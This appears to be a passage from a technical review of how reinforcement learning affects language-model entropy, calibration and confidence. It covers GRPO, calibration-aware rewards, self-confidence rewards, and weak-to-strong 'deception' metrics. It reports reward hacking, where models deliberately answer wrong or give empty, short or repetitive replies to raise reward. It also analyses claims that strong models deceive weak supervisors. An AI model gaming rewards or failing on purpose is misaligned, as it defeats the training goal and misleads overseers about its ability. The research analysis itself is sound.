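
The last two rows are harder to explain. Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to tokens in right answers, because training on right answers alone gave the lowest entropy and training on wrong answers alone gave the highest. They reason that likely tokens are sampled more often and therefore reinforced more often, but Luo and colleagues prove that this isn't enough to cause the collapse. The covariance formula doesn't predict the difference either. For a single prompt, raising the total probability of right answers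 is the same as lowering the total probability of wrong ones, so with enough fresh samples, both kinds of training should push the model in the same direction on average. The difference must come from details that the formula omits, such as reused samples, clipping or small groups.

### Accuracy with entropy held constant

Entropy in the table varies by a factor of 60, while accuracy stays between 42% and 45%. The strongest evidence that higher accuracy doesn't require lower entropy is the run that held entropy near its starting level. Jin and colleagues measured the model's entropy before training, about 0.37, and added a bonus for higher entropy whenever entropy dropped below that value. The training program increased the bonus's weight for as long as entropy stayed too low. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0%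 to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO with four updates.

Keeping entropy up did lower scores on coding and instruction-following tests, which were outside the training data. That run averaged 18.0%, compared with 21.1% for GRPO. Cui and colleagues had also tried an entropy bonus with a fixed weight. Small weights did almost nothing, a large one made entropy explode, and one in between kept entropy stable without improving accuracy.

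Correlations between entropy and accuracy also depended on the task. Jin and colleagues report rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.42 on the five math benchmarks, −0.89 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and 0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following. Lower entropy went with better coding, worse instruction following and no consistent difference in math. Correlations between entropy and the share of math problems solved at least once were all positive, from 0.13 to 0.59. Cui and colleagues' law is best read as describing runs in which nobody intervenes to control entropy, since their own KL-Cov run kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did and still scored better.

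### Right and wrong answers both become more probable

Entropy followed confidence much more closely than it followed accuracy. Jin and colleagues averaged the log-probability per token for each response and compared the averages of right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher averages. GRPO raised the averages for both kinds and narrowed the gap, so the model became more confident in its wrong responses as well as its right ones.

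They repeated this with three other settings. One added a small reward for low entropy (a coefficient of −0.001), and two added rewards for high entropy (0.001 and 0.002). Judging from these values, they found that miscalibration was worst with the reward for low entropy, followed by ordinary GRPO, then the smaller and the larger reward for high entropy. Entropy loss followed the same order.

Much of this agreement follows from how the two quantities are defined. Entropy is the average of −ln p over the tokens a model samples, so a fall in entropy is nearly the same measurement as a rise in the average log-probability of the model's responses.

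The narrowing gap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because log-probabilities can't exceed zero and the gap has less room as the average approaches that limit. If half of a model's responses are wrong and its log-probability per token averages −0.37, right responses could average −0.17 and wrong ones −0.57, a gap of 0.40. With the same split and an overall average of −0.018, as in the run with four updates, the gap can be at most 0.036, with right responses averaging zero and wrong ones −0.036. Dividing every response's log-probability by ten would shrink the gap tenfold without changing the order of the responses or the AUROC.

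These measurements therefore support the claim that losing entropy makes a model more confident in its mistakes. Testing whether it also makes confidence less useful for identifying those mistakes would require the AUROC for the same four settings. Li and colleagues' voting experiments suggest that it doesn't have to, because GRPO's average token confidence was the most useful for choosing among complete solutions to the same problem.

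### A small share of positions

Training changes a model's next-token probabilities more at some positions in a response than at others, which an average over all positions hides. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues at Alibaba compared the next-token probabilities of a trained model with those of its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, at every position in responses written by the trained model. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 0.69 when they don't overlap.

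After training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with clip-higher and no reference-model penalty, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions. For SimpleRL, a GRPO-trained model with tighter constraints, it was close to zero at more than 98%. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions, throughout the whole response.

To test whether the changed positions matter, Meng and colleagues let the base model write solutions and swapped in the trained model's choice wherever the two models diverged by more than a set amount. They also did the reverse. The table gives the results for AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

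| Main writer | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with SimpleRL tokens | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, with base tokens | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model, with DAPO tokens | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, with base tokens | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A small share of the tokens therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. But the procedure needs the trained model at every position to determine where to swap tokens and what to insert, so this doesn't mean the base model was a few edits away from solving the problems by itself.

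Most of the changes reordered tokens that already ranked high in the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Under DAPO, only about 5% of these top tokens had a base probability below 0.01. Meng and colleagues note that these rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter, because the stronger model had more of them.

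The trained model's top token differed from the base model's in about 70% of the changed positions, so not all of this is sharpening. SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions. In a smaller model, clip-higher left the changed positions with higher entropy than the normal clipping limit did.

A model tends to be uncertain where the reasoning could go several ways. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that words that connect or redirect steps, such as "because" and "however", have consistently higher entropy. But the word alone is a poor predictor of what training changes. Meng and colleagues found that "the" was among the most common tokens at strongly changed positions, even though most occurrences of "the" barely changed.

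Suppose 95% of the positions in a response have an entropy of 0.02 and the remaining 5% have an entropy of 2, for an average of 0.119. If training lowers the entropy of the uncertain 5% to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the average falls to 0.044. This is a drop of almost two thirds, even though entropy is unchanged at the other 95% of positions.

### Lost errors and lost solutions

A fall in entropy can also mean that the model has stopped making mistakes. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of complete responses to a problem into three parts:

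H(response) = H(right or wrong) + P(right) × H(response, given right) + P(wrong) × H(response, given wrong).

The equation is exact when a deterministic program checks whether each response is right. Suppose a model has eight equally likely responses to a problem, four right and four wrong. Its total entropy is ln 8, or 2.08. One training run removes the four wrong responses, and another removes two right and two wrong ones. Both runs leave four equally likely responses, so total entropy falls to 1.39 in each case. Accuracy rises to 100% after the first run but stays at 50% after the second, which also loses half of the model's correct solutions.

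| | Right or wrong | Within right | Within wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Only errors removed | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Half of each removed | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.39 |

The token entropy that developers log has a similar problem because it combines the averages for right and wrong responses, weighted by how common each kind is. Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong responses to the same problems in 12 trained models. Wrong responses had higher token entropy in every model, and the difference was clear in ten. If token entropy averages 0.2 for right responses and 0.4 for wrong ones, a rise in accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers the logged average from 0.34 to 0.24, even if the model's uncertainty within each kind of response stays the same.

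They also looked directly for lost solutions. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six variants of reinforcement learning, then grouped the valid, correct solutions to each problem by mathematical strategy. They computed an effective number of strategies from the entropy over these groups. For every trained model, this number was lower than for its base model, ranging from 84% to 99.9% of the base model's value.

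The GTPO variant drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 was only slightly below that of ordinary GRPO, at 61.0% against 63.8% for the smaller model and 71.0% against 71.8% for the larger. But GTPO kept the fewest strategies at both sizes, and the accuracy gap was wider with 64 attempts per problem. GTPO solved 85.6% of the problems at least once with the smaller model and 89.6% with the larger, compared with 93.0% for GRPO at both sizes.

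Models that kept more strategies generally solved more problems in 64 attempts, but the evidence comes from six small models and five larger ones, all from one family and each trained once. Logging entropy separately for right and wrong responses would take little extra work during RLVR, because the checking program already labels every response. Counting strategies is harder because it requires judging which solutions are valid and which share a method.

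## Rewards that pay for calibration and rewards that pay for confidence

The checking program in RLVR grades only the answer, not any confidence that comes with it. Some researchers add a reward for accurate confidence, which should make little difference if reinforcement learning causes overconfidence regardless of what it rewards. Others instead reward certainty without checking whether the answer is right.

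### The best confidence to report

Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is p for every value of q, so the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²,

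where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then

p − [ p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² ] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the true probability is the best report. An honest model earns p², which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For p = 0.6, the expected rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Correctness only | With the squared penalty |
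|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The squared gap, which is the Brier score for a single answer, is one example, and the logarithmic loss used in SFT is another.

### One model trained with and without the penalty

Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train the base Qwen2.5-7B model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with necessary paragraphs removed. One version got the correctness reward (RLVR) and the other got the reward with the penalty (RLCR). The RLCR model learned to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. The last two columns show averages over six question sets that neither model had trained on.

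| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR, prompted for an analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| RLCR, without the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |

The penalty nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also halved calibration error on unfamiliar questions to 0.21, which is still high. The RLVR model put almost all its stated confidence between 0.9 and 1, while the RLCR model used the whole scale, with many scores between 0.4 and 0.8. AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69 for RLCR and 0.50, or chance level, for RLVR, so RLCR's more varied scores also helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

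The evidence that RLVR itself harmed calibration is weaker. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model had a lower ECE than the pretrained model because its accuracy rose so much. On the other datasets, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, but RLVR had never trained the model to state a confidence. Damani and colleagues elicited one by adding a sentence to the end of the model's finished reply, and they used a different prompt for the pretrained model. When they gave the RLVR model the prompt that asks for an analysis, its ECE on those datasets was 0.39, so the apparent harm may come from the prompt.

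Two other models show the same pattern. On unfamiliar questions, RLVR left ECE at 0.48 in OLMo 2 7B and raised it from 0.28 to 0.29 in Qwen3-8B, while RLCR lowered it to 0.20 and 0.17, respectively. The RLVR results are what one would expect from a reward that does not depend on stated confidence.

The RLVR model's solutions still contained usable signs of uncertainty. Given these solutions, a separate classifier estimated the probability that each was correct with an ECE of only 0.07 on HotpotQA.

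### Penalties that make a wrong answer worthwhile

Adding a proper scoring rule to a correctness reward can backfire if its weight is too large. For example, the reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus twice the squared error of the model's stated confidence. If the model has probability p of being correct and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so on hard questions the model can get a higher reward by answering incorrectly on purpose.

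*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tests whether models exploit this. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, after training with each of four rewards. Under the logarithmic penalty, a model gets a higher expected reward by failing deliberately when its probability of success is below about 0.65.

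| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with the squared penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with twice the squared penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% |

On one set of math problems, accuracy fell to almost zero with either of the last two rewards. On another, doubling the squared penalty had almost no effect, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. A model trained on a flawed reward therefore may or may not learn to exploit it. Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the squared penalty alone, with no reward for correctness. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy was zero and its ECE was perfect.

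The same comparison includes rewards for which honesty is always best but errors in one direction cost more. Take an answer with a true probability of 0.6. The formulas for four of the rewards give these losses in expected reward for misstating it by 0.2:

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.4 | Loss from stating 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Squared penalty | 0.040 | 0.040 |
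| Brier-log hybrid | 0.038 | 0.077 |

The more a reward penalized overstated confidence relative to understated confidence, the less overconfident models tended to be after training. The trend held across three small models and several datasets, with one exception where many replies had an invalid format. Models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident. Every model in this comparison had to state a confidence, which removes the main weakness of Damani and colleagues' test. The comparison is good evidence that the reward determines whether reinforcement learning corrects a model's stated confidence, but it doesn't show that the correctness reward created the overconfidence, which may have come from earlier training.

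### How GRPO can spoil a good reward

Both of these experiments omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this step can stop a proper scoring rule from producing calibrated predictions. Their models predicted the probability of an event, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. One test simulated 20 kinds of event with known probabilities. In the other, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly change the activity of a group of other genes, with outcomes taken from laboratory data.

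| Algorithm | Simulation ECE | Gene experiment ECE | Gene experiment AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples. In the simulation, ordinary GRPO ended up predicting the most extreme values available, 0.99 for every event with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every event below it. Accuracy, measured by whether a prediction fell on the correct side of 0.5, was nearly the same for all four algorithms.

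The cause is that all the predictions in a group face the same outcome. Suppose they cluster around a value m with a small standard deviation s, and the event has a true probability of p. When the event happens, the reward is ln q, which has a slope of 1/m near m, so the group's rewards have a standard deviation of about s/m. When it doesn't happen, the reward is ln(1 − q), with a slope of −1/(1 − m) and a standard deviation of about s/(1 − m). The average pressure on the prediction is

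without the division: p/m − (1 − p)/(1 − m)

with the division: p/s − (1 − p)/s = (2p − 1)/s.

The first expression is zero at m = p, so the prediction settles at the true probability. The second is positive for every m when p is above one half. At p = 0.6, the event does not happen 40% of the time, and the steep penalties in those cases should hold the prediction at 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks those penalties to the same scale as the mild rewards in the other 60% of cases, so the prediction climbs to its upper limit.

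The slopes cancel in the same way for the squared penalty. Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias when they calculated GRPO's advantages with a Brier reward, although they did not train a model with it. The calculation doesn't directly apply to ordinary questions, where some samples in a group are right and others wrong.

PPO and RLOO, which are also reinforcement learning algorithms, produced calibrated models with the same reward. So reinforcement learning does not inevitably make a model overconfident, and a proper reward does not guarantee calibration if the algorithm distorts that reward. The gene experiment exaggerates the harm somewhat, because the GRPO model's score on held-out data began to fall early in training and the researchers kept a late checkpoint to see the eventual result.

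### Rewarding agreement only among right answers

RLCR trains the confidence a model states, while the semantic-level reward of Yu and colleagues, described above, depends on how much the model's samples agree. The term it adds to the correctness reward is a for a right reply and 1 − a for a wrong one, where a is the share of the other samples that agree with the reply. The term's weight increases during training from below that of the correctness reward to above it.

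| Model | ECE after RLVR | ECE after the semantic-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.206 | 0.130 |

This reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model has one plausible answer, which is right with probability p. It gives that answer with probability x and otherwise scatters its replies over wrong answers that never match. When the two terms have equal weight, the expected reward per reply is

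1 + (2p − 1)x².

The best choice is x = 1 when p is above one half and x = 0 when it is below. At p = 0.6, the model should therefore always give the same answer, even though sample agreement of 0.6 would be calibrated.

In theory, then, the reward polarizes agreement across questions by pushing answers toward unanimity where the model is probably right and scattering them where it is probably wrong. That helps separate right answers from wrong ones, which fits the large gains in AUROC. ECE may have fallen because the models' answers had often agreed when they were wrong, and scattering those answers lowers confidence where it was too high. The loss in accuracy was largest for Llama on HotpotQA, at 27.0% compared with 30.8% after RLVR.

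### A looser tie to the reference model

In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) keep the correctness reward and change the reference-model penalty. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, with and without the usual penalty, and measured confidence as agreement among ten samples.

| Training | MATH accuracy | TruthfulQA score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 61% | 0.35 | 0.21 |
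| GRPO with the usual penalty | 51% | 0.48 | 0.125 |

Removing the penalty doubled the gain in math but reduced factual accuracy and worsened calibration. The TruthfulQA score fell by 0.14 and ECE rose by 0.11. If the ECE figures also come from TruthfulQA, as the accompanying calibration plots suggest, forgetting could account for the entire rise in ECE, without any increase in sample agreement.

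The usual penalty depends on ln(π/ref), the log-ratio of a token's probabilities under the trained and reference models. This has no upper limit, so it strongly discourages tokens that the reference model considered unlikely. CARE-RFT replaces it with

ln( π / (απ + (1 − α) ref) ),

which can never exceed ln(1/α). With α = 0.8, raising a token from 0.001 to 0.5 gives a value of 0.22, compared with 6.2 under the usual penalty. Lowering a token from 0.5 to 0.001 gives −4.6, compared with −6.2. The model can therefore adopt a rewarded but previously unlikely step at little cost, while the penalty still strongly resists the loss of tokens that the reference model favored.

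According to the paper, models trained this way with GRPO and two related algorithms match the reasoning of unpenalized models and recover the base model's calibration. Because the reward is the same throughout, these differences in calibration come from how far and in which direction training lets the model move. The cap depends on the model's probabilities, not on whether a step is sound, so it restricts a bad habit that happens to earn reward no more than a good one.

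### Certainty as the reward

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, dispense with correct answers altogether. Their method, RLSC (reinforcement learning via self-confidence), maximizes

F = Σ P(y)²,

summed over every response y the model could write. This is the probability that two independent samples are identical, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always writes the same response.

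Maximizing F amounts to rewarding each response with its own probability, whether or not it is correct. The average reward is then F, and a response has a positive advantage only if its probability exceeds F. For three responses with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, F is 0.46 and the advantages are +0.14, −0.16 and −0.36. A natural-gradient step of size η changes the log-odds between responses i and j by η(P(i) − P(j)), so the most probable response gains on the others at every step until it has all the probability. The same expression describes the squeezing effect in DPO, but there the effect is a side effect of training rather than its purpose.

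Sharpening can still improve accuracy while making calibration worse. Suppose a model assigns calibrated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two answers. A random sample is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Full sharpening moves all the probability to the first answer, so the model is right 60% of the time. The model has learned nothing new, and the ECE of its most likely answer has risen from 0 to 0.4.

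The reported gains are much larger than that. After 10 or 20 steps of training on the AIME 2024 problems without their answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 13.3% to 26.7% on that competition, from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva Math. The paper does not measure calibration. It notes that the original model often did not work properly in this evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from more orderly output.

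How much the confidence reward contributed is also uncertain. To stabilize training, the researchers suggest adding a constant such as 0.1 to each response's weight. A 500-token response with an average token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about 7 in a trillion, which is negligible next to the constant. Every long response then gets practically the same weight, and the procedure is closer to imitating the model's own samples than to optimizing the objective above.

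### What happens in longer runs

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen models with three similar rewards, based on low entropy, high average log-probability, and distance from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, eventually below its starting level. The table shows the number of correct answers among Qwen2.5-3B's roughly 500 responses to MATH500.

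| Training steps | Right, in the required format | Right, in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

So the early gain came entirely from formatting. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence, but their evidence is a drop in the use of words such as "but" and "wait", not a measurement of calibration. Qwen2.5-Math, the model family used for RLSC, kept improving throughout training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its extensive training in mathematics, which suggests RLSC's results may not extend to other models.

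He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of confident errors in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems, rewarding each sample that matched the most common answer in its group. The average reward is therefore the share of samples that agree on that answer. At first, the model did as well as one trained on the true answers. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. Entropy also fell faster than in the run with true answers. The two runs differed only in the source of the reward, so the reward must account for the divergence between them.

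He et al. tuned four training settings for each of five certainty rewards, and nearly every configuration eventually degraded. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. RLSC's reward led to very short answers, because multiplying fewer probabilities gives a larger product. Rewards for low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which the model's measured confidence rose as its answers became less useful.

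He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, training corrected two wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

Training on a wrong answer sometimes helped a model solve other problems. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong and again trained a separate copy of the model on each. These copies learned to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong. On both, the responses the model was most confident in were usually right, so a general increase in sharpness helped.

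## A weak-to-strong experiment that proposes confidence variance as a warning

He and colleagues had the right answers to their math problems, so they could tell that their model was becoming confidently wrong. People who supervise a model that knows more than they do may not have such answers. Researchers imitate this situation by having a small, "weak" model stand in for the human supervisor and label training data for a larger, "strong" model. Burns and colleagues introduced this setup in 2023 and found that strong models could outperform their weak supervisors. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), strong models trained this way still trail models trained on true labels, and confidently wrong weak labels can derail their training when the data shift.

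In a paper first posted in April 2026 and later revised, Osooli and colleagues propose using the variance of the strong model's pairwise preference confidence as a warning sign for this kind of training. In their experiments, the strong models whose confidence varied most tended to make the most confident errors where the weak model was unsure.

### Earlier work on what the weak supervisor misses

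The idea builds on *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which examines where a strong model goes wrong when a second goal conflicts with the one its weak teacher is training it toward. The teacher's goal was harmlessness. In one setup, whenever the strong model made a harmful prediction, an extra reward pushed it further in that direction. In another, the strong model also trained on human comparisons of helpfulness.

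Yang and colleagues looked at the test pairs that a strong model got right without the conflict and wrong with it. Their deception score is the share of these pairs that are known to the strong model but not to the weak one. They count a pair as known to a model if, after training on true labels, the model gives the correct reply a confidence of at least 0.75. For reward models trained from the GPT-2 and OPT families, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest teacher. The scores rose as the ability gap between the two models grew. Preference training with DPO and with SimPO, a related method, gave the same pattern.

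Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as evidence of deception, but random errors would also produce one. If 30% of the test pairs are known only to the strong model, and the conflict flips judgments at random, the score is 0.3. They partly addressed this by showing that the score grew faster than the share of such pairs as the strong model improved, which counts against purely random flips. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceiving weak ones.

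A simpler explanation is that the teacher's labels are least reliable on pairs outside its knowledge, so they do the least to counteract a conflicting goal there. Yang and colleagues tried training only on labels that were correct and confident, and the deception score did not fall. That result fits this explanation too, because the filter removes the pairs outside the teacher's knowledge, and the harmlessness training then no longer covers them. Adding a model of intermediate ability between teacher and student did lower the score. Each result comes from a single run, and none of the experiments used PPO.

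### Four combinations of SFT and reinforcement learning

Osooli and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the weak model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the strong one. They took 15,000 preference pairs each from PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and split each sample into three sets of 5,000. They trained the weak model on human labels for the first set, then used it to choose the better reply in each pair of the second. They trained the strong model on those choices and used the third set, with human labels, for testing.

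Each model was trained with either SFT or reinforcement learning, giving four combinations per dataset. SFT used only the preferred replies, while reinforcement learning used a reward model fitted to the same preferences.

C is the pairwise preference confidence defined at the start, with the reply that people preferred placed first, so the strong model is wrong when its C is below 0.5. For a margin τ, blind-spot deception is

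(pairs with strong C below 0.5 − τ and weak C within τ of 0.5) / (pairs with strong C below 0.5).

At the main setting of τ = 0.25, the score is the share of the strong model's errors where its C is below 0.25 and the weak model's C is between 0.25 and 0.75. A C of 0.25 means the rejected reply's typical token probability is three times the preferred reply's. Despite its name, the score does not involve intent. In the revised version, Osooli and colleagues describe it as a way to locate risky failures, not as proof of strategic behavior.

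| Dataset | Weak model | Strong model | Variance of strong model's confidence | Blind-spot deception | Strong model's errors out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.0138 | 0.002 | 2,494 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RL | 0.0160 | 0.019 | 2,513 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | SFT | 0.0136 | 0.006 | 2,498 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | RL | 0.0880 | 0.457 | 2,339 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.0252 | 0.023 | 2,491 |
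| HH-RLHF | SFT | RL | 0.0406 | 0.162 | 2,802 |
| HH-RLHF | RL | SFT | 0.0250 | 0.040 | 2,500 |
| HH-RLHF | RL | RL | 0.0502 | 0.073 | 2,722 |

When the dataset and the kind of weak model were the same, the strong model trained with reinforcement learning always had the higher variance, by a factor of 1.2 to 6.5, and the higher deception score.

Across the eight settings, variance and blind-spot deception have a rank correlation of 0.929, where 1 would mean that the settings fall in exactly the same order on both measures. Leaving out the one extreme setting still gives 0.893. Within each dataset, the correlation is 0.8 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.6 for HH-RLHF, though four settings are too few to conclude much. The paper's p-value of 0.001 for the full correlation treats the settings as independent, but they share two datasets, a handful of weak models and one starting point for the strong model.

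Variance did better than the two other statistics that Osooli and colleagues highlight. The covariance between the two models' confidence had a rank correlation of 0.595 with deception. The other statistic is an upper limit on the strong model's error:

limit = ( √(weak model's error) + √(misfit) )².

Here misfit is the average squared difference between the two models' confidence values, and error is the average squared difference from a target based on human labels. As with distances on a map, the strong model can't be further from the target than the weak model's distance from it plus the distance between the two models. This limit had a correlation of 0.833. It is not a fully separate alternative to variance, because misfit grows with the strong model's variance, all else being equal.

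The HH-RLHF results include a clear counterexample to the general pattern. The strong model with the highest variance had a deception score of 0.073, while another with lower variance scored 0.162. The lower-variance model scored higher at every margin tested, from 0.10 to 0.49.

### Spread and confident errors at chance accuracy

The error counts in the table's last column affect how to read the correlation. Random guessing would produce about 2,500 errors in 5,000 pairs. The strong models made between 2,339 and 2,802, and five of the eight were within 15 of 2,500. Two of the models trained on HH-RLHF did clearly worse than chance. The model with by far the highest deception score made the fewest errors.

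When accuracy is at chance, a wider spread produces more confident errors almost by definition. Suppose a model's values of C form a bell curve centered on 0.5 and are unrelated to which reply people preferred. Half the values fall below 0.5 and count as errors. Widening the curve pushes more values below 0.25, where they count toward the deception score, and just as many above 0.75, where they are confident right answers and do not count toward it.

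A second score in the paper, broad deception, provides a test of this simple model. It counts every confident error except those where the weak model is confidently right. The third column below shows the share of errors that would fall under 0.25 if C followed a bell curve with the published variance, which is the only experimental result used in the calculation.

| Dataset | Weak model, strong model | Standard deviation | Expected share of errors below 0.25 | Broad deception in the paper |
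|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT, SFT | 0.117 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT, RL | 0.126 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL, SFT | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL, RL | 0.297 | 0.399 | 0.486 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT, SFT | 0.159 | 0.115 | 0.138 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT, RL | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.238 |
| HH-RLHF | RL, SFT | 0.158 | 0.114 | 0.132 |
| HH-RLHF | RL, RL | 0.224 | 0.264 | 0.300 |

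The match is close except in the widest setting, where a bell curve can't be right because it would extend well beyond 0 and 1. Ranking the eight settings by broad deception also gives the same order as ranking them by variance, for a rank correlation of 1. A relationship this close suggests that the two columns mostly measure the same thing.

Showing that spread signals danger would require testing a model that is usually right. Suppose training teaches a model to recognize the safer reply in half of all pairs. Its C rises from 0.5 to 0.95 on those pairs and stays at 0.5 on the others. The standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.225, higher than in seven of the eight settings. A warning based on variance would flag this model even though training improved it and it makes no confident errors.

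The share of wrong answers that are confident can be compared with the share of right answers that are confident. If C was above 0.75 for as large a share of the RL-trained model's right answers on PKU-SafeRLHF as it was below 0.25 for its wrong ones, the model was confident about nearly everything and its errors were not unusually confident.

### Why the strong models were near chance

One possible reason is that the weak model's labels had little to do with human preferences. Osooli and colleagues did not report label accuracy, which their analysis did not need, but their covariance figures provide some indirect evidence of it. These figures compare the weak model's confidence in the reply that people preferred with its confidence in the reply it labeled as better. The two values are equal when the human and weak-model labels agree; otherwise, one is C and the other is 1 − C.

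The covariance between the two numbers would equal their variance if the labels always agreed, and would be about zero if they agreed at random half the time. The published covariances range from −3% to 4% of the variance. If average confidence is near 0.5, this corresponds to agreement on about 49% to 52% of pairs, counting pairs more heavily when the weak model's C was far from 0.5. This estimate is indirect and could miss correct labels on pairs where C was close to 0.5. If it is roughly right, the strong models were learning from labels not much better than random, so they should not be expected to recover human preferences.

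The confidence formula is probably another reason. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested 14 open models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They measured how often the preferred reply had the higher average log-probability per token, which is how often C is above 0.5. The results ranged from 49.5% to 52.9%, including for models trained with RLHF or DPO.

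Training on the preferred replies alone barely helped, and DPO seldom reversed a wrong ranking. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly by the time validation loss was lowest.

DPO can achieve most of the possible reduction in loss on many pairs without changing which reply is more probable. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected reply a log-probability 50 higher than the preferred one, a gap that is easy to reach with long replies. With β = 0.1, DPO has to raise the margin m from 0 to 5 before the preferred reply becomes more probable. By then, the loss on that pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.007, and most of that drop happens well before m reaches 5.

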